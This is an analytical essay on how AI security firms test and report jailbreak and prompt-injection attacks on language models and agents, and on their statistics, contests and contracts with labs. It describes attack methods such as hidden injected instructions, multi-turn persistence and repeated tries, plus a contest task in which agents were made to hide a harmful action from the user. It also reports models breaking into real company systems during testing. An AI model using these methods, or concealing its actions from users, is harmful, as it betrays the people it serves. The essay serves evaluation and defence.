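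A classifier typically gives each message a score, and the filter blocks messages that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more innocent messages. A filter that blocks everything detects 100% of attacks, so a detection rate is meaningful only with the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

Combining defences helps because they miss different attacks. Pfister and colleagues tested a search for forbidden words, a second model that checked the conversation, and detailed instructions to the chatbot itself. When they sent the same attacks to each defence, only 14.5% of the attacks failed against all three. On the game level that combined the three defences, 2.9% to 6.4% of the players who reached it won, depending on the chatbot's task.

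False alarms also add up when filters are combined. If three filters each block 0.5% of innocent messages, and rarely the same ones, together they block almost 1.5%. Pfister and colleagues found that strong instructions to the chatbot made its answers to harmless questions noticeably shorter, even when it blocked nothing. A vendor that counts only blocked messages would miss this.

### A success rate of what?

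An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals achieved, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a tester has 100 goals and makes 50 attempts at each. If 90 of the 5,000 attempts succeed and achieve 60 of the goals, the success rate is 1.8% of attempts or 60% of goals. Both figures are correct, but a vendor selling tests will naturally prefer the higher one, while a vendor selling filters will prefer the lower.

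Researchers have made misleading comparisons by giving one attack more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported an 89% success rate for its new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method got 392 replies to each forbidden request and picked the most promising, while the older method got one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

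They then tested how often simply repeating a question would get an answer. They asked a Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful questions, 50 times each, without any jailbreak and at a high randomness setting. The model answered 83% of the questions at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% against the same model, though with a different judge.

But the 83% figure also overstates the danger, because many of the 160 questions were hardly harmful, and answering those doesn't show that a model is dangerous. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering the ten questions about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's rules in only one case.

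### What 98% means to a persistent attacker

Check Point claims a detection rate of more than 98% for Lakera, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has probability p of getting through, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a filter that stops exactly 98% of attempts, p is 0.02, and this chance is just over 50% after 35 attempts and about 87% after 100.

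Real attempts are not independent. A classifier normally gives the same message the same score each time, so resending a blocked message usually fails. The 2% is also an average, so products with the same advertised detection rate can differ greatly in how many attack goals succeed after repeated attempts. If every goal had a 2% chance on each attempt, 100 attempts at each would achieve 87% of the goals, but if 2% of the goals always worked and the rest never did, the same number of attempts would achieve only 2%.

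Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in an experiment with 100 forbidden requests. The average chance of success on a single try stayed near 20% at most randomness settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

The 87% figure is therefore an upper limit for an attacker who just repeats the same attack. An attacker who learns from each refusal can exceed it, because p rises as they learn. The testing loop works this way, as do Gandalf's players.

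A company can also stop the attacker from trying 100 times. If the filter ends the session at the third alarm, an attacker with a constant 2% chance per attempt gets through with probability 1 − 0.98^3, or about 6%. In the Gandalf data, a limit of three would have stopped 75% of the attacks that no single defence caught, because those players had already raised alarms with earlier attempts. Attackers can get around the limit by opening new accounts. Harmless users can also lose their accounts. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, about 1.4% of harmless users who send 100 messages would reach the limit. The same people would probably be affected repeatedly, such as a security analyst who pastes in suspicious emails all day.

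### How many alarms are real?

Whether Check Point's claimed false-alarm rate of under 0.5% is low depends on how rare attacks are. Take one million messages, of which 1,000 are attacks, and a filter with exactly 98% detection and 0.5% false alarms:

| | Messages | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 98% | 980 |
| Harmless messages | 999,000 | 0.5% | 4,995 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 5,975 |

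The filter's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is only about 16% (980 of 5,975). On a test set that is half attacks and half harmless messages, the same filter would have a precision of more than 99%, so precision on a test set is a poor predictor of precision in use.

Check Point's figures are limits, so the filter may do better than either. Even if it caught all 1,000 attacks, its precision would still be only 17%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 50%. For a buyer with few attackers and many customers, hundredths of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate therefore matter more than the difference between 98% and 99% detection.

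The harm from low precision depends on what happens after an alarm. In a million messages, 4,995 false alarms may be tolerable if the chatbot just asks the customer to rephrase, but if an analyst investigates every alarm, five-sixths of that work is wasted. The problem is worse for agents, because one task can involve many checks. With 50 checks per task and independent errors, a 0.5% false-alarm rate would interrupt 22% of harmless tasks.

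### What outside tests have found

Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed much more often than the usual test sets suggest. Nasr and colleagues, mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences and reported success rates above 90% against most of them, although most were originally published with rates near zero. Filters from Protect AI and Google failed more than 90% of the time against an automated attack with access to their confidence scores. Someone attacking a live product would usually see only whether it blocked the message, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to the success rate expected in practice.

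Results also depend heavily on the test set. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), an academic comparison, LLM Guard caught 98% of harmful requests about phishing but raised false alarms on 30% of the harmless ones. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails caught 93%, with 28% false alarms. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught about 1%, probably because it looks for other kinds of harmful content.

LLM Guard did far worse in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), which mixed real injections with harmless messages that contained attack-like language. It caught none of the injections when false alarms were capped at 1%, and 0.3% of them when the cap was 5%. The paper compares its authors' own models with LLM Guard, so they had some interest in LLM Guard doing poorly. But their test resembles the work of a security department, where people routinely discuss attacks.

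*Safety-Flag* (2026) gave four free filters and a group of general-purpose language models identical items to classify:

| System | Harmful items missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 50.2% | 3.8% |
| Aegis | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| General-purpose models (average) | 18.2% | 32.9% |

None of the filters comes close to the 98% detection and 0.5% false alarms that Check Point claims for Lakera Guard. Lakera Guard was not among the filters tested, though, and the test items may be harder than ordinary traffic, so the results don't refute the claim.

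The general-purpose models raised far more false alarms than the filters in this test, but *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) found the reverse for prompt injections hidden in legal contracts. Contracts are full of commands, which makes them difficult for a filter that has learned to associate commands with attacks. When told to consider whom an instruction was aimed at and what it would do, two Claude models caught four times as many of the relevant attacks as the best filters, with fewer false alarms.

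The best value came from using a cheaper model to check every contract and a stronger one to review its alarms. This caught 90% of the attacks with no false alarms on the test's ordinary contracts, and cost 6.5 times less than using the stronger model throughout. A law firm can wait a few seconds for such a check, but a customer-service chatbot may still need the specialised product, because a filter that must answer within 50 milliseconds has no time to call two large models.

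Vendors also test their rivals' products. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark report on a filter that competes with Lakera Guard, compares the two products' detection rates at the same false-alarm rate, which is the right method. It also credits Lakera with publishing results on more test sets than the filter's other competitors. But the report is not an independent source, because the filter's vendor chose the tests and ran its own product on them.

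### What a buyer can infer from a test report

A successful attack with a full transcript is the most reliable evidence in a vendor's report. The buyer can read it, repeat it and see whether the result matters to their business. It proves that the tested version had the weakness, even if the vendor's judge was poor and its percentages are worthless.

A report of no successful attacks is much weaker evidence. Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and all fail. If the true success rate were 1%, this would happen about 5% of the time, so the buyer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1% for attempts of that kind. But if the rate were just below 1%, an attacker who made 100 such attempts would still have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The buyer also learns almost nothing from the 300 failures about approaches the tester didn't think of.

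Progress between two reports is also hard to interpret. If the attack success rate falls from 20% to 5% after a repair, the system may be safer, or the vendor may have changed the judge or made fewer attempts per goal. Rerunning the old attacks with the old judge would show whether the repair stopped them. Testing whether it stops other attacks requires new ones, written by someone who knows about the repair.

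A buyer cannot rank two filters by their advertised rates unless both vendors tested on the same messages. False-alarm rates are easier for a buyer to check than detection rates. A bank could run 10,000 of its past customer messages through each filter and have staff read whatever it flags. If nearly all the messages are harmless, a filter with a 0.5% false-alarm rate should flag about 50, few enough to read in an afternoon. To check the detection rate, the bank would need realistic attacks that neither vendor had trained on, and most of the people who could write them work for companies that sell filters.

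## What have the companies shown in public about weaknesses in AI models?

Most people who could check a vendor's claims work for vendors, but some of their findings are public. Since 2025, Gray Swan, Lakera and Cisco have published studies that name the models they broke and give figures for how easy each one was to break. They have published far fewer of the attacks they used. The studies also contain very little evidence that developers fixed any weaknesses as a result.

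The people behind two of these firms published automated jailbreaks before most of the industry existed. Zou, Kolter, Fredrikson and their colleagues published theirs in July 2023. Later that year, *Tree of Attacks* showed that software could find jailbreaks without access to a model's inner workings. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, including Yaron Singer of Robust Intelligence, wrote that paper.

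### Agents that obey strangers

The largest studies concern agents, AI systems that can act through tools such as an email account or a calendar. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran a contest with the UK AI Security Institute in which people tried to make agents break their own rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Researchers from both organisations wrote it, and some also have posts at Carnegie Mellon, Oxford or the Center for AI Safety.

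The contest offered $171,800 in prizes and covered 22 models in 44 simulated situations. In one of them, a medical office's assistant had to keep other patients' records private. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempted attacks, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. At least one succeeded against every model in every situation. The paper's average success rate is 12.7%, apparently because it divides successes by user sessions, and a session can contain several attempts. Attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time when the instructions were hidden in material the model read, compared with 5.7% when they were typed directly into the chat.

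Gray Swan then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. Most models broke their rules in nearly all the situations within 10 to 100 tries. Every attack in the set had already worked on some model, so the result shows how well proven attacks carry over to other models, but it is weak evidence of how quickly an attacker starting from nothing would succeed.

Some of the 62,000 successes weren't genuine. In one situation, contestants had to make an agent speak French, which its instructions forbade. One contestant got it to repeat "week-end", a French word that looks English, 100 times, and the automated judge accepted this. The paper gives no estimate of how often this happened. The total is probably too high, because contestants could appeal rejected attacks but had no reason to appeal wrongly accepted ones.

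*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up contest, held in late 2025, with a harder task. Attackers had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep its final answer from revealing it. For example, an assistant looking for urgent emails might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user would miss the deadline without knowing anything had gone wrong.

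Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts to break 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 0.5% rate is not very reassuring, because contestants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

Real attackers would usually find these attacks harder than the contestants did. Contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off their filters, and it ran most of the models without the extended reasoning many of them can do before answering. But contestants had only one injection per conversation and couldn't adapt it to the agent's response. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-step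 attacks like these, which seems fair.

Skill varied greatly among the contestants. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the most versatile family, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Lakera ran its study, *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025), as a game. It recruited 947 players for a new version of Gandalf, its password game, which replaced the password with ten simulated agents to attack. The authors worked at Lakera and the UK AI Security Institute, and the lead contact now has an address at Check Point, which bought Lakera. The game randomly assigned each player to one of seven models. Players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded.

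The team kept the 210 attacks that worked best on average across the seven models and ran each one five times against 34 models. The resulting benchmark, b3, scores each model from 0 to 1 on how close the attacks came to their goals, not on how often they succeeded. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the attacks best.

b3 allows a cleaner comparison than a contest because every model faces the same attacks, whereas people in a contest choose which models to attack. But it probably makes newer models look more secure than they are, because the players wrote their attacks against seven models available at the time, and nobody adapted the attacks to later models. Bazinska and colleagues found that newer models were generally more secure than their predecessors, but part of this improvement may reflect the age of the attacks. The ranking barely changed when they selected the attacks differently, but this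 doesn't remove the problem if the alternative attacks came from the same players.

### DeepSeek's 50 failures

Cisco's researchers have concentrated on jailbreaks. In *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* (January 2025), Cisco tested DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that had just become famous for matching American rivals at a much lower reported cost. The six researchers, including Singer, came from Robust Intelligence, which Cisco had bought the year before, and the University of Pennsylvania. They randomly chose 50 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and used software to search for a jailbreak for each.

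All 50 attacks on DeepSeek worked. According to SecurityWeek, the attack success rate was 26% for OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% for the other models, which ITPro lists as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Fifty prompts are enough to show that DeepSeek was very weak against this attack, because if its true rate had been 94%, the chance of 50 successes in a row would have been about 5%.

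Cisco's results are not enough to show that DeepSeek was the weakest model. Futurism reports that 96% of the attacks on Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded, which means that it withstood two out of 50, while DeepSeek withstood none. If two equally weak models withstand two attacks between them, the same model will have withstood both about half the time. Llama's result also undermines Cisco's explanation that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised its safety, because Meta had plenty of money and its model did almost as badly.

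Fortune (2025) repeated the perfect score, reporting that the model had "failed every single test". *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, published by the Washington policy institute CSIS, cites the result in a discussion of risks to the United States and its allies. A finding that DeepSeek and Llama were about equally easy to jailbreak would have been more accurate but would have made a much weaker case against a Chinese model.

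### What happens when the attacker keeps talking

A later Cisco report, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its four contributors all worked at Cisco, and none of them was named on the DeepSeek study. They compared single-message attacks with attacks that continue over a conversation. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the tests used more than 1,000 prompts per model. Cisco ran them with AI Defense, a product it sells, according to IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025).

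Attacks spread over a conversation succeeded two to ten times as often as attacks in a single message. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* gives success rates from 25.86% against Google's model to 92.78% against Mistral's. Cisco's researchers attribute the differences largely to developers' priorities, and say Meta and Alibaba put capability ahead of safety. This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because it covers only eight models, which differ in many other ways.

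Press coverage made the results sound worse than they were. VentureBeat's headline says models block 87% of single attacks but only 8% when attackers persist. The 8% can't be an average for the eight models, because Google's model alone stopped about three-quarters of the persistent attacks. The 8% is close to the figure for Mistral's model, the weakest of the eight.

In May 2026 Cisco extended the comparison to 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made about 7,000 attacks in conversations across the whole group. These are some of their success rates:

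| Model | Single messages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |

All three of Amazon's Nova models did far better in conversations than in single-message tests, which suggests that something is wrong with the comparison. More messages can't make a determined attacker's task harder, because the attacker could always stop after the first. The two tests must therefore differ in something besides persistence, perhaps in the content requested or in what counts as one attack. The same difference could account for part of the increase in the other models' rates, so GPT-5.4's ninefold rise doesn't show that persistence alone makes attacks nine times as effective.

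The samples are also less reliable than the totals suggest, because the 7,000 attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, about 97 per model, and attacks within one conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together. Conley and Chang accepted the verdicts of Cisco's testing system without rechecking them, and they give no error rate for its judge. They do say that they deliberately chose difficult prompts and tested the models without the filters a finished product might have.

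HiddenLayer's best-known disclosure came in April 2025, when the company announced that a single prompt template had jailbroken leading models from all the major developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. One working example per model proves that the weakness exists, so the finding is useful even without a success rate, but it can't be used to rank the models.

### Where the studies check one another

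Anthropic's models did well in nearly every study. Claude models took the top places in Lakera's benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 did best in Cisco's single-message test and was second only to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite in Cisco's conversations. The results of Gray Swan's contests would look suspicious on their own, because Anthropic helped sponsor the spring 2025 contest, proposed the next one, and commented on the design and the paper. But Anthropic's involvement is unlikely to explain results that three firms obtained with different attacks.

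The firms have also corrected one another. Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest found no consistent benefit from letting a model reason before it answers. Bazinska and colleagues found that reasoning made most models more secure, except for some of the smallest, and noted that this contradicts Gray Swan's result. Cisco later found that switching on reasoning halved the success rate of conversational attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast. Gray Swan's second contest offers only one comparison, in which repeated attacks on Moonshot's Kimi K2 worked 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without. On balance, reasoning probably helps. No single firm's study would have justified this conclusion, and outsiders would have had trouble trusting a developer's own tests.

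### Do the firms name their own customers?

Gray Swan names its customers even when their models do badly. Google DeepMind is a customer, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last in the second contest. The paper also gives success rates for models from four other clients: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The firm could have spared its clients embarrassment by publishing the ranking without names. It did hide the names from contestants, who saw only random labels so that they wouldn't favour a target.

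However, the customers had agreed to this exposure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the spring 2025 contest, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the 2026 paper. The contest has since become a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026 and says that Reflection is co-sponsoring a new bounty in which people attack its model Beam. A developer that expected to do badly could decline to sponsor, but Gray Swan could still test its public models. The contests also included models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which the paper does not name as partners.

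Unreleased models are harder to track. The spring 2025 contest included several among its 22 models, but Gray Swan's later test of 19 models covered only the contest models that were publicly available, plus newer ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. The later test therefore left out at least five of the contest models.

Lakera sells mainly to businesses, so publishing b3 didn't put an important source of income at risk. Cisco's position is less clear, because *Shields up* refers to Cisco's own observations of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which suggests that the two companies cooperate to some extent. Cisco still reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 worked five times as often in conversations as in single messages.

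### What stays private

The firms release a lot of software and very few strong attacks:

| Study | What anyone can get | What the firm keeps back |
|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Results, example scenarios, the judge's instructions and some sample attacks | The leaderboard's attack collection |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Results, testing software and 95 attacks | Nearly all the other successful attacks |
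| Bazinska and colleagues | Results, code, scenarios and the weaker attacks | The 210 strongest attacks |
| Conley and Chang | Success rates by model and type of attack | The prompts and conversations |

Gray Swan and Lakera say they hold attacks back because criminals could use them and because developers could train a model to resist those particular attacks, which would raise its score without making it much safer. Conley and Chang give no reason and don't mention releasing their data.

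The worry about misuse is reasonable. Dziemian and colleagues found that the 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, so anyone who obtained them could attack almost every agent on the market. By contrast, the 95 attacks that Gray Swan released had worked on Alibaba's Qwen but failed on every commercial model.

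But this caution leaves outside researchers with misleading material. Lakera's public attacks score 0.18 on average, compared with 0.56 for the 210 it withholds, so a university group that tested a model with the public set would find it much safer than Lakera does. The group's main obstacle is access to the attacks rather than money, since Gray Swan says its 2025 experiments on attack transfer cost around $1,000 to run. The group would have to ask Gray Swan for an evaluation on the full set.

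Gray Swan shares more with developers and governments than with the public. It gives each partner laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and it gives the British and American government institutes everything. This is a sensible way to get weaknesses fixed, but it also lets the laboratories train on some of the material that the firm withholds from the public partly to prevent such training. To address this, Gray Swan writes new scenarios for each contest, so a model trained only against the old attacks should do badly in the next one.

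A third reason, which the firms don't mention, is that unpublished attacks are part of what Gray Swan sells. Publishing a strong attack would help its competitors as much as criminals. Safety and commercial interest both favor withholding attacks, so an outsider can't tell how much each contributes to the policy. Governments' access to the full contest data is the best protection against abuse of this secrecy, because it lets someone who doesn't sell filters check the results.

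### Did anyone fix anything?

Lakera took the clearest position on notifying developers. Bazinska and colleagues said they were contacting every affected developer before releasing their data and offering each the chance to patch its models. Gray Swan's partners knew about the contests because they sponsored them, and they received the attacks afterwards. *Proprietary Problems* mentions no advance notice to any of the five companies it ranks.

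None of these studies reports that a developer repaired a particular weakness. One reason is that there may be nothing specific to repair. Cylance could patch its antivirus model within days, but a language model is useful because it follows instructions in ordinary language, and it cannot reliably identify who they come from. Bazinska and colleagues therefore call these weaknesses insecure features rather than bugs.

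A developer can still train its next model to resist attacks better. When Gray Swan replayed its collection of successful attacks, they worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time and on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 16% of the time. The comparison favours the newer model, though, because the collection included attacks that contestants had written specifically for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody had yet tried to adapt one to Gemini 3 Pro.

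DeepSeek seems to have learned less from its publicity. *Security Stress Test*, by the nonprofit FAR.AI, examined the later model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every harmful request that the testers made directly, but low-skill attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. A published jailbreak for the model's predecessor also still worked without changes, after more than a year of embarrassing headlines for the company.

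### Openness or advertising?

This record may be evidence that the market rewards openness. A firm that breaks a famous model gets attention from newspapers and customers, so it has a reason to publish results that the developer would prefer to keep quiet. An employee of the developer has no such incentive. The firms' practice of naming models supports this reading, as does Lakera's decision to add its test code to a toolkit run by the UK AI Security Institute, where other people can find mistakes in the code.

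But the pursuit of publicity gives companies a reason to release only part of what researchers need. Readers will remember that Gemini came last whether or not Gray Swan publishes the attacks that beat it. Publishing them would bring little extra attention and would give away a product. A firm that cared only about publicity and sales would release striking numbers and withhold the means of reproducing them, which is close to what Gray Swan and Cisco do. Lakera releases more, but not the attacks that determine its rankings.

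The less flattering reading is that firms that sell protection exaggerate the danger, and the best evidence for it comes from Cisco. *Proprietary Problems* says in its subtitle that frontier models "collapse" under repeated attack, yet attacks on eight of the 15 models succeeded less than 17% of the time. The report also advises buyers to commission independent tests if a developer won't supply the figures, and Cisco sells such tests. HiddenLayer likewise presented its universal jailbreak as a reason to buy monitoring products such as its own.

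Still, the companies' commercial interests don't account for the weaknesses they report. FAR.AI found DeepSeek's newer model about as easy to break as Cisco had found the older one. Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work for laboratories that would rather their models looked safe, broke most of the published defences they tried. Gray Swan, which sells a filter, published attack success rates as low as 0.5% and explained why real attackers would have a harder time. The firms seem to exaggerate mainly in their titles and choice of comparisons, but the underlying result, that a persistent attacker can break any current model, holds up well.

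The firms' commercial interest is easiest to see in what they didn't test. Gray Swan asked developers to turn their filters off, Lakera added no outside filters to b3, and Cisco tested models without them. Each choice makes sense in a study of models. But while attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 of Gray Swan's scenarios, the paper doesn't show whether Cygnal, the company's own filter, would have stopped any of them. Gray Swan could run that test, since it has both the filter and the 8,648 attacks.

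## What do contracts with frontier laboratories let the testers see, do and publish?

A contract with a frontier laboratory can give a testing firm access to versions of a model that the public will never use. In return, the firm works to the laboratory's timetable and usually needs its approval to publish pre-release findings. OpenAI has published excerpts from such contracts, and several developers have answered a survey about theirs. The excerpts and survey answers contain little about who is responsible when a test goes wrong. That question became urgent between July and September 2026, when four developers admitted that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests by one contractor, Irregular.

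### From the commission to the report

OpenAI's work with Irregular is the easiest engagement to follow because both companies have described parts of it. It dates back at least to OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, when Irregular was still called Pattern Labs. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI developers about safety, published OpenAI's answers about how outsiders tested that model.

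Each tester had its own subject. Pattern Labs examined whether o3 could evade detection, attack a simulated network and exploit software flaws. METR, a nonprofit, measured how well the model worked on its own, and Apollo Research looked for deception. OpenAI says such testers use their own methods. This arrangement suits specialists, but it lets OpenAI decide which dangers outsiders test.

OpenAI now also gives testers guidance on getting the best performance out of its models, according to its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), and asks them to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its coding agent. This is sound because a clumsy setup can hide a dangerous ability. When the UK AI Security Institute let models process ten times as much text in a hacking test, their performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the limit. OpenAI's advice therefore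 probably makes its models look more dangerous, but a tester who relies on it will have trouble noticing anything it leaves out.

Testers of o3 received early versions as well as release candidates. OpenAI lists access to the model with its normal filters, to the model without them, and to a version not trained to refuse harmful requests. Testing that last version shows the most harm the model could do if an attacker got past every safeguard. Testers could send more requests than ordinary customers, up to a cap, and the longest continuous access lasted more than two weeks. Another developer in the survey reported more than three weeks of access and no cap, but declined to name its testers.

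Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives 48 to 72 hours as a typical turnaround, in which the company runs at least thousands of simulations on the new model and on an older one for comparison. Several clients can also need fast testing at the same time. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired Irregular, and in November 2025 all three released major models within about two weeks. Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight* describes the company as a trusted partner during that period. Three days is enough to run a prepared set of tasks, but it leaves little time to design new ones in response to what the model does, or to read what happened in each simulation.

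The developer may also be able to see the tester's tasks during the test, and could train its next model on them. OpenAI told the survey that it will avoid keeping this data on request if that is technically feasible, but for some new models it isn't. According to a later edition from the Future of Life Institute (2025), Google DeepMind doesn't log or keep what outside testers send, though testers share prompts and replies where both sides agree.

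The laboratory has the most control at the end of the process, when the results are interpreted. Google DeepMind's testers choose their methods and hand over their analyses and raw data, then the company's own experts rate the severity of the harms and write the reports. OpenAI and its testers agree on excerpts for the system card, but OpenAI makes the final decision. It also shows testers any summary of their findings before publishing it, so they can at least object if it is misleading.

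### Permission to publish

The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published let testers use their work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information, and has OpenAI's written approval. The definition of confidential information covers the testers' own results, anything an unreleased model produced, and the terms of the contract.

Suppose a tester discovers in May that an unreleased model can break into a simulated bank. If OpenAI releases that model unchanged in June, the tester can repeat the test on the public version and, according to OpenAI's survey answers, publish the result without asking. But if OpenAI retrains the model first and the released version fails the test, the May result stays private unless OpenAI agrees to let the tester publish it. This matters little to customers, who will never use the May version, but it deprives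 other researchers of evidence of how fast dangerous abilities are developing and how close OpenAI came to releasing a model with one. One of the excerpts lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model will probably be obsolete.

Irregular has still published a good deal about OpenAI's models. It says that its report on GPT-5 followed a request from OpenAI and that OpenAI cited the work in the model's card. *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* came out the day the model was released. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* adds tests on real commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. It also praises OpenAI's commitment to testing, praise that an outside assessor would do better to leave out.

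Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex did well on single hacking tasks but completed none of the scenarios that required a multi-stage attack. OpenAI had little reason to withhold approval for publishing this result, because failure in a test of dangerous abilities is good news for the developer. A better test of its openness would be whether it approved publishing a finding, made a few days before release, that a model had an unexpected ability to do harm.

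Irregular also compares its clients' models with others. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, solved none of the multi-stage scenarios, while GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. GPT-5.2 also outperformed GPT-5.2-Codex, a version specialised for programming, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the models differ in ability or Irregular changed the setup between the two reports.

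The terms that matter most for a tester's independence are not public. OpenAI's excerpts don't include the fee, the length of the contract or the conditions for ending it. They also don't specify who pays if a model does damage during a test, or how soon one side must tell the other about an accident. OpenAI doesn't say which testers signed these terms, so Irregular's and Gray Swan's may differ. Because the terms are confidential, a tester who signed them couldn't disclose the missing ones without OpenAI's consent.

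### What a mention in a system card means

Gray Swan announced that 11 recent system cards cite it but didn't list them. Link says they include cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A sample of cards for three Anthropic models released before the announcement (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview) supports the claim for Anthropic. The sample has no cards from OpenAI or Meta.

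The figures in these cards come from several different tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark with a fixed set of attacks. SuperAlign, a blog, reproduces results for Opus 4.6 from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures for the later Opus 5. In each case, the percentage is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within the permitted number of attempts:

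| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Shade, computer use, safeguards off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Shade, computer use, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Shade, programming, safeguards on or off | 200 | 0% |
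| Claude Opus 5 | Later benchmark for hidden instructions | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Later benchmark for hidden instructions | 15 | 2.0% |

Comparing 63% with 2.0% would greatly overstate how much Anthropic's models improved, because the attacks and the number of attempts both changed. The fair comparison is within the later benchmark, where the rate was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The effect of the safeguards on Opus 4.6 is also uncertain. The two percentages match 11 and 8 successes out of 14, so the test may have covered very few situations.

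Even specialist journalists have mixed up the tests. VentureBeat attributes the Opus 4.5 figures to Shade attacks on programming agents, while The Decoder attributes them to the benchmark. The Decoder is probably right, because it also reports scores for rival models, and Anthropic's card puts the benchmark and the programming tests under separate headings.

A citation may also mean only that a laboratory used a firm's product. SuperAlign describes the Opus 4.6 results as Anthropic's own tests with Shade, a Gray Swan tool. If that is right, Anthropic ran the attacks itself, and Gray Swan supplied the tool but did not vouch for the model. The firm had a larger role in testing Mythos Preview, according to *Gray Swan*, an online summary of that model's card that describes the firm as carrying out the tests.

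During that work, Gray Swan and Anthropic found faults in the benchmark's grading, corrected them, and published the new numbers. Grading errors should be corrected, but a developer has much more reason to look for failed attacks graded as successes than for successful attacks graded as failures. If the developer does most of the checking, the corrected score will probably understate how often attacks succeed. Gray Swan's contestants had the opposite incentive when they appealed rejected attacks.

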